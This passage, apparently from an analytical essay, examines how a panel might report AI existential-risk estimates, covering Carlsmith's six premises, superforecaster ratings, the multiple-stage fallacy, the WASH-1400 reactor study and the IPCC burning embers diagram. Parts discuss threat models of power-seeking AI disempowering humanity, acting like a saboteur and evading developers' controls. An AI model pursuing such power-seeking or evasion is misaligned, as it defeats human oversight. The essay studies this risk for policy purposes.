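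The policymakers then saw the main climate models' range of predictions for a particular emissions path, and gave their probabilities again, assuming that path. About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 61% moved towards it. Another 18% didn't change any of their four figures. Overall, their new answers were closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecast. The researchers repeated the experiment with 140 European business students who had trained for a simulated climate negotiation. The students started from similar beliefs but moved further, and 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly.

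Some of this caution may have been justified. Bosetti and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew about controversies over the models could reasonably give their own views more weight. But the active negotiators' views stayed further from the forecast than those of the other policymakers at the conference, and it seems unlikely that the negotiators all had better grounds for doubting it.

### Whether people read an overall number more fairly

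The critics' last objection is that advocates can pick the ratings that suit them. The experiments on wording suggest that advocates can also describe even a single rating in whichever way suits them. Teigen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people thought a patient should try a cure if its success was "possible" but not if it was "uncertain", though the two words conveyed the same probability. If a panel rated disempowerment "about as likely as not", a campaigner could say there was a chance of it and a company could say it was far from certain, without either misreporting the panel. A number leaves less room for this, although Teigen and colleagues found that even "30–40%" led most people to focus on the possibility that the event would happen.

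Wide ranges may also encourage people to believe what they prefer. Bosetti and colleagues cite *Seeing what you want to see*, a paper by Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory on how imprecise ranges strengthen this tendency. Six likelihood terms leave a very wide range for the conclusion, so a sceptic and an alarmed reader can both find their own view in it.

An overall number would remove that freedom, but the Paris results suggest that policymakers would not give up their own opinions. The forecast they received was already a summary, and about four in five did not adopt it. A minister who thinks the risk is 30% might go down only to 20% after hearing a panel's estimate of 5%.

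It is less clear that the policymakers in Paris believed what they wanted to believe. Their median probability for keeping warming below 2°C was only 8%, even though the agreement's goal was to stay "well below" 2°C, so their starting beliefs were hardly wishful. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have hesitated to give answers that differed from their country's official position. The researchers also found that policymakers were more confident in their starting beliefs than the students were. Either could explain why the policymakers changed their minds so little, but the experiment can't show which did.

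A minister has to contradict the panel openly to discount an overall number, but can avoid doing so with six component grades by quoting just the lowest. A journalist could then object only by multiplying the grades together, which many of the Bavarian students failed to do.

How a panel presents its number also makes some difference. Bosetti and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see one of three versions of the climate forecast. One gave the average and the range that covered 90% of the models' predictions, another added a dot for each model outside that range, and the third had a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw all the dots generally moved closest to the forecast, while students responded in much the same way to all three versions. An AI panel could copy the third version by plotting each member's overall probability beside the median. This might work less well for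 a catastrophe, because the extra dots helped with every outcome except warming of more than 4°C, the most extreme of the four.

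## Forecasters who rated both the premises and the conclusion

Several groups of forecasters have rated the premises of Carlsmith's argument and also estimated the probability of its conclusion. We can therefore check whether a minister who received only the premise ratings would arrive at the same estimate of the risk. In one case, the minister's figure would have been about a fifth of the forecasters' own estimate.

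### Carlsmith and the reviewers

Carlsmith gave brief reasons for each of the original ratings:

- Timelines, 65%: a personal forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion.
- Incentives, 80%: many tasks probably require systems that plan and understand the world, though collections of specialised systems might do the work instead.
- Alignment difficulty, 40%: developers don't directly control what their systems aim for, but testing may expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them.
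- High-impact failures, 65%: some developers will be careless and countries will struggle to coordinate, but smaller accidents should give warning.
- Disempowerment, 40%: a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might still regain control.
- Catastrophe, 95%: Carlsmith admitted to not having thought about this premise very much.

Carlsmith called the resulting 5% estimate unstable. Low and high ratings for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10% without giving new premise ratings, so readers could see that it had at least doubled but not why. If only the rating for disempowerment had changed, it would have had to rise from 40% to nearly 80%.

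Open Philanthropy also asked others to review the report, and twelve allowed it to publish their comments. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk.

Reviewers who gave the same overall probability could still disagree widely about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the risk at about 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance of enormous damage if the first three premises held. The engineer gave these two premises 90% and 10%. If somebody built such systems tomorrow, Wallace's other ratings would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's would imply 2.5%. A minister who had seen only the overall probabilities could not have foreseen this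 difference.

### Two answers from the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions. In September 2022, 21 of them independently rated the premises and the conclusion. They later discussed their answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. In May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

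| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the ratings** | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Overall probability given** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

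A minister who received only the six medians from 2023 would multiply them and get 0.2%, although the superforecasters' median for the conclusion was 1%. The $50 billion inspection programme described earlier, which would remove a tenth of the risk, is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5%, so the minister would reject it at 0.2% but fund it at 1%.

The minister would also have wrongly concluded from the premise ratings alone that the group was becoming less worried. Between the two rounds, the product of those ratings fell by about three-quarters, while the median for the conclusion roughly tripled. Some of the change may be due to the people who joined later.

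One cause of the mismatch is that the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' own products, because a different person may be in the middle on each premise. In 2022, 17 of the 21 superforecasters gave a single figure for every premise and for the conclusion. Fifteen of those 17 were reasonably consistent, with a conclusion within a factor of two of the product of their own figures for the premises. Yet the product of the group's medians for the premises was about three times its median for the conclusion. The mismatch in 2023 was in the opposite direction.

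The other two superforecasters put the overall risk far above the product of their own premise ratings. One's ratings multiply to 0.007%, compared with an overall estimate of 5%, and the other's multiply to 0.4%, compared with 15%. They may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. They may also have misread the last premise, which is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if it happened. They rated it at 6% and 10%, fairly close to their overall figures, as though they were estimating how likely a catastrophe was. If several people made this mistake, it would have lowered the group's median for that premise and made the group's product too low. Without each person's final answers, a reader can't tell how much of the fivefold gap in 2023 came from misreadings and how much from the use of medians.

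The overall probability also depended on how the question was worded. Good Judgment separately asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. The combined probability is about 2.4%.

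This second question allowed another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen, so the answer should be higher than 1%. It is harder to explain why the group gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance when it had given 80% to Carlsmith's timelines premise. Carlsmith noted that the two definitions differ, but wasn't sure they differ enough to justify the gap. Publishing two overall judgements still allows selective quotation, because a campaigner could quote the 6% and a company the 1%, and both would be quoting the same forecasters accurately.

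### Where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree

Carlsmith's overall probability was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, but the superforecasters were more worried on the first three premises. Their 2023 medians imply a 42% chance that the systems will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them and that alignment will be hard, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Including the fourth premise brings the two close together, at about 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI systems have done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. For the last two premises together, Carlsmith's ratings multiply to 38% and the superforecasters' to 2%.

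A minister could use these ratings to decide on the $5 billion measure described earlier, which is worth its cost if the risk of trillion-dollar damage is above 5%. The risk is above 5% on both sets of ratings, so the two sides could both support the measure while disagreeing about how likely people are to recover from such damage.

A minister can also examine, without any probabilities, whether people would recover. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave disempowerment 95%, for two reasons. He thought an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so a survivable disaster of that size was unlikely to come first. If one did, he expected governments to fail to act on the warning. Covid-19 did about $10 trillion of damage, but Soares did not expect the world to ban gain-of-function research, which includes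 experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

Carlsmith, who replied in the text of the review, found the Covid example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He also imagined a rogue AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and expected this to lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought events were unlikely to fall in so narrow a range. A minister who has dealt with a pandemic or a nuclear regulator may have a useful opinion about which precedent is closer, but could not have learned from the figures 1% and 77% that this was the point in dispute.

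Carlsmith gave the last premise 95%, while the superforecasters gave it 40%. He was less inclined to defer to them on this premise because he regards it as largely a matter of ethics. Skill at predicting elections does little to qualify someone to judge whether a future run by machines would be bad. An elected government might reasonably want to make that judgement itself, and separate ratings allow it to. If the minister replaced the superforecasters' 40% with 95%, the product of their ratings would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. Their overall rating of 1% already includes their own view of the premise, and a minister who saw only that figure could not remove it.

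Overall, Carlsmith's views moved only slightly towards those of the superforecasters. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their forecasts about the distant future, where they have less of a track record.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think the method makes all these products too low. They call the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with a tiny number. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His main example in *The multiple stage fallacy* was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

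By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. If his odds at each of the last two were still even, his probability of winning the nomination should have been at most 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to the reference article *Multiple stage fallacy*. The article says a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have no better than even odds at the next. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver probably rated the later stages using his existing view of Trump, without updating it for Trump having won the earlier ones.

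So the multiplication is sound, and the criticism applies to the conditional ratings. If the earlier premises came true, the people who predicted trouble would have been right several times and would deserve more trust about the next premise too. Carlsmith agreed in principle, but saw no strong real-world link between how soon powerful AI arrives, how hard it is to align and how well governments respond.

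Soares argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each step pushes the probability of the conclusion towards 1 in 64 (about 1.5%) for any six-step argument and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for any three-step argument. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the number of steps had strongly influenced it.

Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three premises: the systems are feasible (65%), alignment is hard (35%) and the result is an existential catastrophe (20%). The product was again about 5%. Soares tried both versions and got 77% from three premises and 69% from six. Neither trial is a strong test, since each already had a settled view of the answer, and Carlsmith acknowledged being used to thinking in terms of the six premises. But it is a little surprising that doubling the number of premises made so little difference to either result if that number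 mattered as much as Soares suspected.

Carlsmith's other reply was that some events really do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The right number of premises depends on the argument. Carlsmith thought this one needed at least three, because advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

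Soares also proposed testing the estimate by breaking survival, instead of catastrophe, into conditions. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Soares's illustrative ratings of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. For instance, people might solve an easy problem in ten years. The same mistake is possible in the other direction. An author who lists many routes to a disaster and slightly overrates each one will get too high a total, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests.

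When a person's direct estimate of the conclusion differs noticeably from the product of their premise ratings, the direct estimate is usually higher. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave premise ratings that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. The two inconsistent superforecasters also gave direct estimates that were higher than their products. Soares's view that splitting the argument makes people too cautious would explain this pattern. But the students who watched marbles drawn from boxes also gave combined events too high a probability, even though the correct answer was known in that case. The gap could therefore mean that the premise ratings are too low or that the direct estimate is too high, and a panel that found one in its own figures would have to look for the cause.

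The charge also doesn't fit the superforecasters' low total very well. They gave 80% and 90% to the first two premises and 5% to disempowerment, rather than drifting towards even odds at every step. A critic can still say that they failed to imagine a world in which misaligned AI had already done enormous damage, but that is an objection to one rating and would have to be argued directly.

### Froolow's recalculation

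The online writer Froolow, who has a background in health economics and thought the usual estimates were too high, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions resembled Carlsmith's, but assumed that AGI would be invented, set no deadline of 2070, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people order an AI system to cause. Multiplying the average ratings for each step gave 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For those 14 respondents, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

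Froolow then applied a method that three researchers had used to explain why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Low ratings had more effect than high ones. For example, if four steps are rated 60% and a fifth is rated 10%, the product is about 1%, and rating the sixth step 100% can't raise it.

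Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and for 5,000 numbers it is the 5,000th root. Very small numbers pull it down sharply. The simple average of the same results was around 15%, so most of the fall from the starting figure of 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average.

The simple average is the right one for a minister weighing costs against expected losses. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The minister then faces a risk of about 10%, because in half of the cases it is 20%. The geometric mean is about 0.4%, which would lead the minister to reject an inspection programme well worth its cost. Froolow warned against putting too much weight on the 1.6%, and cared more about the spread. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, research to determine which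 it is could save a great deal of money.

Froolow acknowledged another problem with the random mixing: it treats the answers as unrelated, so one person's optimism about alignment may be paired with another's pessimism about disempowerment. If one respondent rates two steps at 90% each and another rates both at 10%, multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 25%.

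The survey did help locate the disagreement. The experts were more worried than the respondents as a whole, and Froolow traced almost all of the difference to one step, whether a misbehaving AI system would go on to disempower humanity. The experts rated this step at 76% on average, compared with 57% among all respondents. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differ widely on this step.

### The 2022 tournament

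The 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with experts on AI and other dangers and encouraged them to persuade one another. Afterward, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Argument had done little to close this roughly eightfold gap. However, one participant later wrote that hardly any arguing took place in their group, so the result may be weaker evidence that the forecasters were hard to persuade.

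The two sides also agreed on many of their forecasts of shorter-term AI developments, but still disagreed about extinction. Some organisers of later modelling work inferred from this that the superforecasters were sceptical of long arguments about the future in general, rather than of a particular premise. The ratings of Carlsmith's premises suggest a more specific explanation, at least for the superforecasters in that exercise. They accepted the early steps more readily than Carlsmith did, but disagreed with him about whether people would regain control.

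## The US reactor study whose overall risk figure was withdrawn

In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its best-known estimate of the danger from nuclear power, but told its staff to keep using parts of the analysis behind it. Ten weeks later, a serious reactor accident tested that decision. Reactor engineers had much better data than anyone has on AI, so the episode shows what can go wrong with or without an overall probability, even when the data are fairly good.

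The government had already tried describing reactor risk without an overall figure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1957 report by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, on the worst accident a large reactor might cause. The report described alarming consequences but gave no realistic probability for them. Some experts had refused to estimate one because any figure would imply that the probability could be known. Opponents of nuclear power made good use of the report. For an update in 1965, the agency paid for a probability estimate and got figures as low as one in 10 quadrillion per year, which it sensibly didn't believe. It never published the update, which described even worse consequences. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the agency promised a new study instead.

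### From a broken pipe to a probability

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400. No US commercial reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from smaller failures that engineers had seen.

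The team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to possible causes, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. The team used the fault trees and failure rates for valves and pumps, often from other industries, to estimate how often each system would fail. It then multiplied the probabilities along each path of the event tree.

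For one of the two reactors it examined, the team put the chance of a large pipe break at one in 10,000 per year. It put the chance of a break followed by failure of the emergency water injection at about one in 500,000 per year, which implies that the injection would fail after about one break in 50. That one-in-50 chance is a conditional probability, like the ratings of Carlsmith's later premises. It includes the possibility that a large break would send a piece of a pump's flywheel through the emergency system.

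The trees for this reactor contained about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences. The team discarded those that made no physical sense, leaving about 650, then those too improbable to affect the result, leaving 78. It estimated the overall chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

### The figures the public saw

The NRC published a short summary with the study. According to the summary, with 100 reactors running, the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country was one in 200 per year. Most core melts would kill nobody, so the risk to a person living near a reactor was about one in 5 billion per year. An accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that did the same.

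The graphs comparing reactors with fires, dam failures and air crashes counted only deaths soon after an accident. A later table showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Small notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five either way.

Rasmussen's team left society to decide whether the risk was acceptable. But in the press release, which Hendrie (1979) later quoted to Congress, the commission described the risks as "very low" compared with other natural and man-made risks and repeated the one-in-5-billion figure. An opponent of nuclear power could just as accurately have quoted the one-in-200 chance of a core melt.

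Officials had begun promoting the results before the final version appeared. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, compared the odds of a major accident to those of drawing four of a kind twice in draw poker. According to Bartel, critics objected that the odds in poker are far more certain than the study's estimates.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and asked for a new summary. The commission instead appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the general method sound and wanted regulators to use it more widely.

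The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which pushed the figure up. The team may also have underestimated the chance that one cause would disable several components at once, which would have pushed it down. The reviewers were sure only that a factor of five greatly understated the uncertainty, and they didn't offer a replacement.

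One calculation they criticised estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. Each rod had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing. If the rods failed independently, the chance that all three would fail was one in a trillion. If one in 100 failures affected every rod, the chance was one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two, the kind of average that Froolow later used for AI risk, and got one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind", and they would have preferred a range.

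The team had also extended its results from two reactors to 100 without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Many of the other reactors lacked an automatic pump control that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in one of the two studied.

The reviewers judged that the summary described the report poorly and had "lent itself to misuse". Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that nobody should have attached it to the study. Meanwhile, the NRC's research and regulatory priorities didn't adequately reflect some of the Rasmussen team's most useful findings, which were that small leaks, human errors and events requiring a sudden shutdown contributed substantially to the risk.

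### Parts without a total

The commission accepted the review on 18 January 1979. Hendrie, its chairman, told three congressional subcommittees that it had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. The commission expected staff to keep using the component parts where the data and methods were good enough, for example to compare the importance of two accident sequences or the merits of two designs. Staff were not to base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, and where data were inadequate, they were not to give an absolute probability that a system would fail. They could still compare the overall results with other risks if they also reported the wide uncertainty.

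A comparison can be useful even when the absolute figures are wrong. Rasmussen's team had found that in one reactor, only two one-way valves kept high-pressure water out of a weaker pipe leading outside the containment building. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the other then broke, radioactive material could escape directly into the air. The NRC team put the chance of this at about one in 250,000 per year and calculated that monthly tests would make it about 20 times smaller. The tests would be worth doing even if the first figure were wrong by a factor of ten. By the time of the Lewis review, the affected reactors had a remedy.

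Withdrawing the overall risk figure also damaged the reputation of the rest of the study. *The Washington Post* reported that the NRC had called the study unreliable, and *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support, although the commission had said neither about the study as a whole. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, agency historian Thomas Wellock quotes a former official who recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

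On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The controls indicated that the valve was shut. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

This was a small leak made worse by human error. Before Rasmussen's study, safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. His team estimated that, in the pressurised-water reactor it examined, leaks through holes between half an inch and two inches wide would melt the core about seven times as often as large breaks, because small leaks were more common and the emergency systems for them were not much more reliable. A regulator who took this finding seriously would have had good reason to examine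 how operators handled small leaks, whatever the overall risk was.

However, the study did not predict the exact accident. Bartel points out that Three Mile Island had a different design from the reactor in the study, and that the team had not identified a sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread a meter. The component findings were still a good guide to where to look.

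The accident was some evidence that the total was too low, but it can't establish by how much. If US commercial reactors had run for 400 reactor-years by then, a true rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year would have meant only about a 2% chance of a core melt in that time. A rate five times higher, at the edge of the published range, would have meant about a 10% chance. A large NRC study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, produced results similar to Rasmussen's and suggested that plants were somewhat safer. Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, later said that the Rasmussen study's accident frequencies were "more or less right". The commission may therefore have withdrawn a figure that was roughly correct. In 1979, though, nobody had enough evidence to know that, and the published error range implied more certainty than the evidence supported.

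### Why regulators wanted a total again

The accident revived interest in risk assessment, and some of the NRC's advisers soon wanted an overall safety standard. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that US law required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. Regulators had approved reactors for decades without directly answering "how safe is safe enough?" A ranking of accident sequences shows regulators which danger to reduce first, but not when they have reduced the risk enough.

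In May 1979, less than two months after the Three Mile Island accident, the expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety recommended numerical safety goals. The committee knew that risk was hard to quantify and that engineers would often have to use judgement, but it thought goals could provide "important yardsticks" for that judgement. Two official inquiries into the accident also urged the NRC to explain what it considered safe enough.

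In 1980 the committee made a trial proposal to limit the chance of large-scale fuel melting to less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year, twice the rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the rate was much lower, because of sabotage, earthquakes and other complications. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactivity. It also proposed limits on the risk of death to individuals and to society, and spending on further improvements of up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented and $5 million for each early death prevented. The NRC history describes the choice of such criteria as mainly a social and political task.

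The commission adopted a policy on safety goals in 1986. One goal was that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the other concerned the risk to society. Core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the core, was only a "subsidiary objective". Callan (1997), *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, responded to the chairman's request for the staff's views on making it a fundamental goal. NRC (2000), a paper for the commissioners, gives the staff's reason for such a change, which was that the existing goals dealt with harm to people but none stated the commission's policy on preventing core damage or on balancing prevention against limiting the harm afterwards.

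Core damage frequency combines the risks of pipe failures, pump failures and operator errors into one figure, but it covers only part of the path to a disaster. It leaves out the weather, the evacuation and the health effects of radiation, and the Lewis review found that the models of all three needed improvement. The product of Carlsmith's first four premises is also partial, since it goes only as far as a trillion dollars of damage.

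Regulators also used these totals differently. In 1975 officials had presented a total as proof that reactors were safe. With a safety goal, they compare a plant's total with a stated threshold, which the plant may fail to meet. The operator still has to estimate the plant's risk, so the uncertainty remains, but others can check the estimate against the threshold.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

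The reviewers accepted Rasmussen's use of expert judgement because the experts were rating individual steps and had experience with similar equipment. They warned that judgement could lead to major errors where there was no experience, and gave the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel as an example. The NRC team calculated that a rupture would contribute noticeably to the chance of a core melt only if it were at least 100 times more likely than the team had estimated. In Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, the total depends heavily on disempowerment, the step with the least experience behind it.

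The team also checked its predicted failure rates for two safety systems against data from working reactors, and both were within about a factor of two. An AI panel could test some of its ratings this way, for example by comparing predictions of how often AI systems break safety rules with how often they do so in use. It has no such check for the later premises. If the Lewis reviewers found a range of a factor of five too narrow for reactors, a panel should be very reluctant to publish a range that narrow for an AI catastrophe.

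The study's methods also carry over imperfectly to AI. Rasmussen's team could eliminate most accident sequences because they were physically meaningless, and it left out deliberate human acts such as sabotage. An AI system that sought power could act more like a saboteur than a worn valve, looking for paths its developers had overlooked. The team also refused to multiply its results to cover 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because future designs would differ. Any forecast of AI risk to 2070 has to cover systems nobody has designed yet.

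Relative comparisons remain possible for AI, within limits. The commission's instructions let staff compare accident sequences only if the sequences were similar enough that the lack of data did not invalidate the comparison. A comparison of two ways of preventing the same model from evading its developers' controls might meet that condition, but a comparison of the risk from power-seeking AI with the risk from terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen probably would not, because the evidence for the two risks is so different.

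## The climate panel and the question of what counts as dangerous

US law required "adequate protection" from nuclear reactors without defining it. Similarly, in the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system, but they didn't specify the level. The treaty says only that ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue sustainably. Governments didn't agree on a global temperature limit until 2010. The IPCC rated the risks for them but never called any amount of warming dangerous.

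### Why the panel leaves the word to governments

The IPCC gives overall judgements on questions of fact. In 2021 it stated, without a likelihood term or confidence level, that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Whether a given amount of warming is dangerous also depends on what people value. Two governments could accept the same forecast of what 2°C would do to coral reefs and harvests but disagree about whether preventing that damage was worth the cost. The IPCC's *What is dangerous interference with the climate system?* (2007) says that science can only partly answer its title question, which "inherently involves normative judgements".

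Rajendra Pachauri, the panel's chairman, told its authors in a 2003 speech that others should decide what level of interference was dangerous, and that the panel's credibility depended on staying out of such decisions. The speech is quoted by Mahony, a geographer who interviewed the panel's authors and studied its review records.

One chapter of the climate panel's 2007 report listed seven criteria for identifying the most serious vulnerabilities, including the size of the harm, its timing, its likelihood and whether people could adapt. The seventh was the importance of whatever was at risk. *Assessing dangerous climate change* (Smith, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) explains that the chapter's writers applied only the first six because they thought importance was for decision-makers to judge.

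An AI panel could follow this example by declining to call a risk "dangerous" or "acceptable". But the example is no reason to withhold a probability that AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070, because whether they will is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. Only the last of Carlsmith's six premises is mainly a matter of values, so a panel that refused to give a probability for the other five together would need another reason, such as a lack of evidence.

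### Five ratings and no total

In its 2001 report the IPCC tried something between a list of findings and a verdict. It sorted the effects of warming into five "reasons for concern":

- **Threatened systems:** coral reefs, tropical glaciers, small island states and other things that warming could destroy for good.
- **Extreme weather:** heat waves, floods, droughts and storms.
- **Distribution of impacts:** how unevenly the harm falls on different countries and groups.
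- **Aggregate impacts:** the worldwide total, measured mostly in money.
- **Large-scale discontinuities:** abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

A diagram gave each reason a vertical bar, plotted against the rise in global temperature. White meant little or no risk, yellow meant harm to some systems, and red meant severe or widespread harm. The colours blended into one another like glowing coals, so the authors called it the "burning embers" diagram. Smith and colleagues later updated it, and every bar turned red at a lower temperature than before:

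| Reason for concern | Where red began, 2001 | Where red began, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened systems | 1–2°C | About 1°C |
| Extreme weather | 1–2°C | Just below 1°C |
| Distribution of impacts | 2–3°C | 1–2°C |
| Aggregate impacts | 2–3°C | Just above 2°C at most |
| Large-scale discontinuities | Above 4–5°C | About 2.5°C |

These temperatures are increases since 1990. Governments count from pre-industrial times, which adds about 0.6°C.

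The diagram had no sixth bar for the total. Smith and colleagues write that no single measure could describe all the harm within one bar, let alone across all five, and that nobody could rank the five objectively by importance. They still combined very different kinds of harm into one colour within each bar, so each bar is an overall judgement on its own subject.

Any one of the five reasons could be enough to justify action, whereas Carlsmith's argument needs all its premises to hold. A reader might think the loss of the world's coral reefs was reason enough to act, even if the global economy was unharmed. Readers can't multiply the bars together, and anyone who wants a single limit has to decide how much each bar matters.

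Readers soon used the colours in the climate panel's chart to judge how much warming is dangerous. In 2004 two climate scientists, Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider, marked the temperature at which each bar turned red and treated the marks as estimates of where danger begins. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) describes how the two scientists used these estimates to calculate that climate policy could cut the probability of dangerous warming from about 45% to almost zero. A Greenpeace writer in Australia told readers to run a finger along the 3°C line and concluded that current policy led well into "the danger zone". Mastrandrea and Schneider later helped to write the chart's 2009 update, whose caption warns against reading the colours as a measure of dangerous interference.

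The warming limit a reader takes from the 2001 diagram depends on how the reader combines its bars. Someone who considers warming dangerous once any bar turns red would set the limit between 1.6°C and 2.6°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Mastrandrea and Schneider's method put it at about 3.5°C. Someone who waited for all five bars to turn red would allow about 5°C. According to *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015), people have used the diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global danger threshold.

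Critics of component ratings predict that each side will assemble the conclusion it prefers, as happened here. But these readers differed mainly about what matters, which the panel had deliberately left open, whereas an official who averages Carlsmith's conditional probabilities instead of multiplying them has made a mistake.

### How the authors chose the colours

The 2001 authors read the available studies, argued about them at their meetings and agreed, without a formula, on where each bar should change colour. Mahony interviewed 13 scientists who worked on the diagram or its later versions. One pointed to parts where the authors had "no data points" at all and had to rely on judgement. The authors blurred the boundaries between colours on purpose, because they could not claim that 1.9°C was good and 2.1°C was bad.

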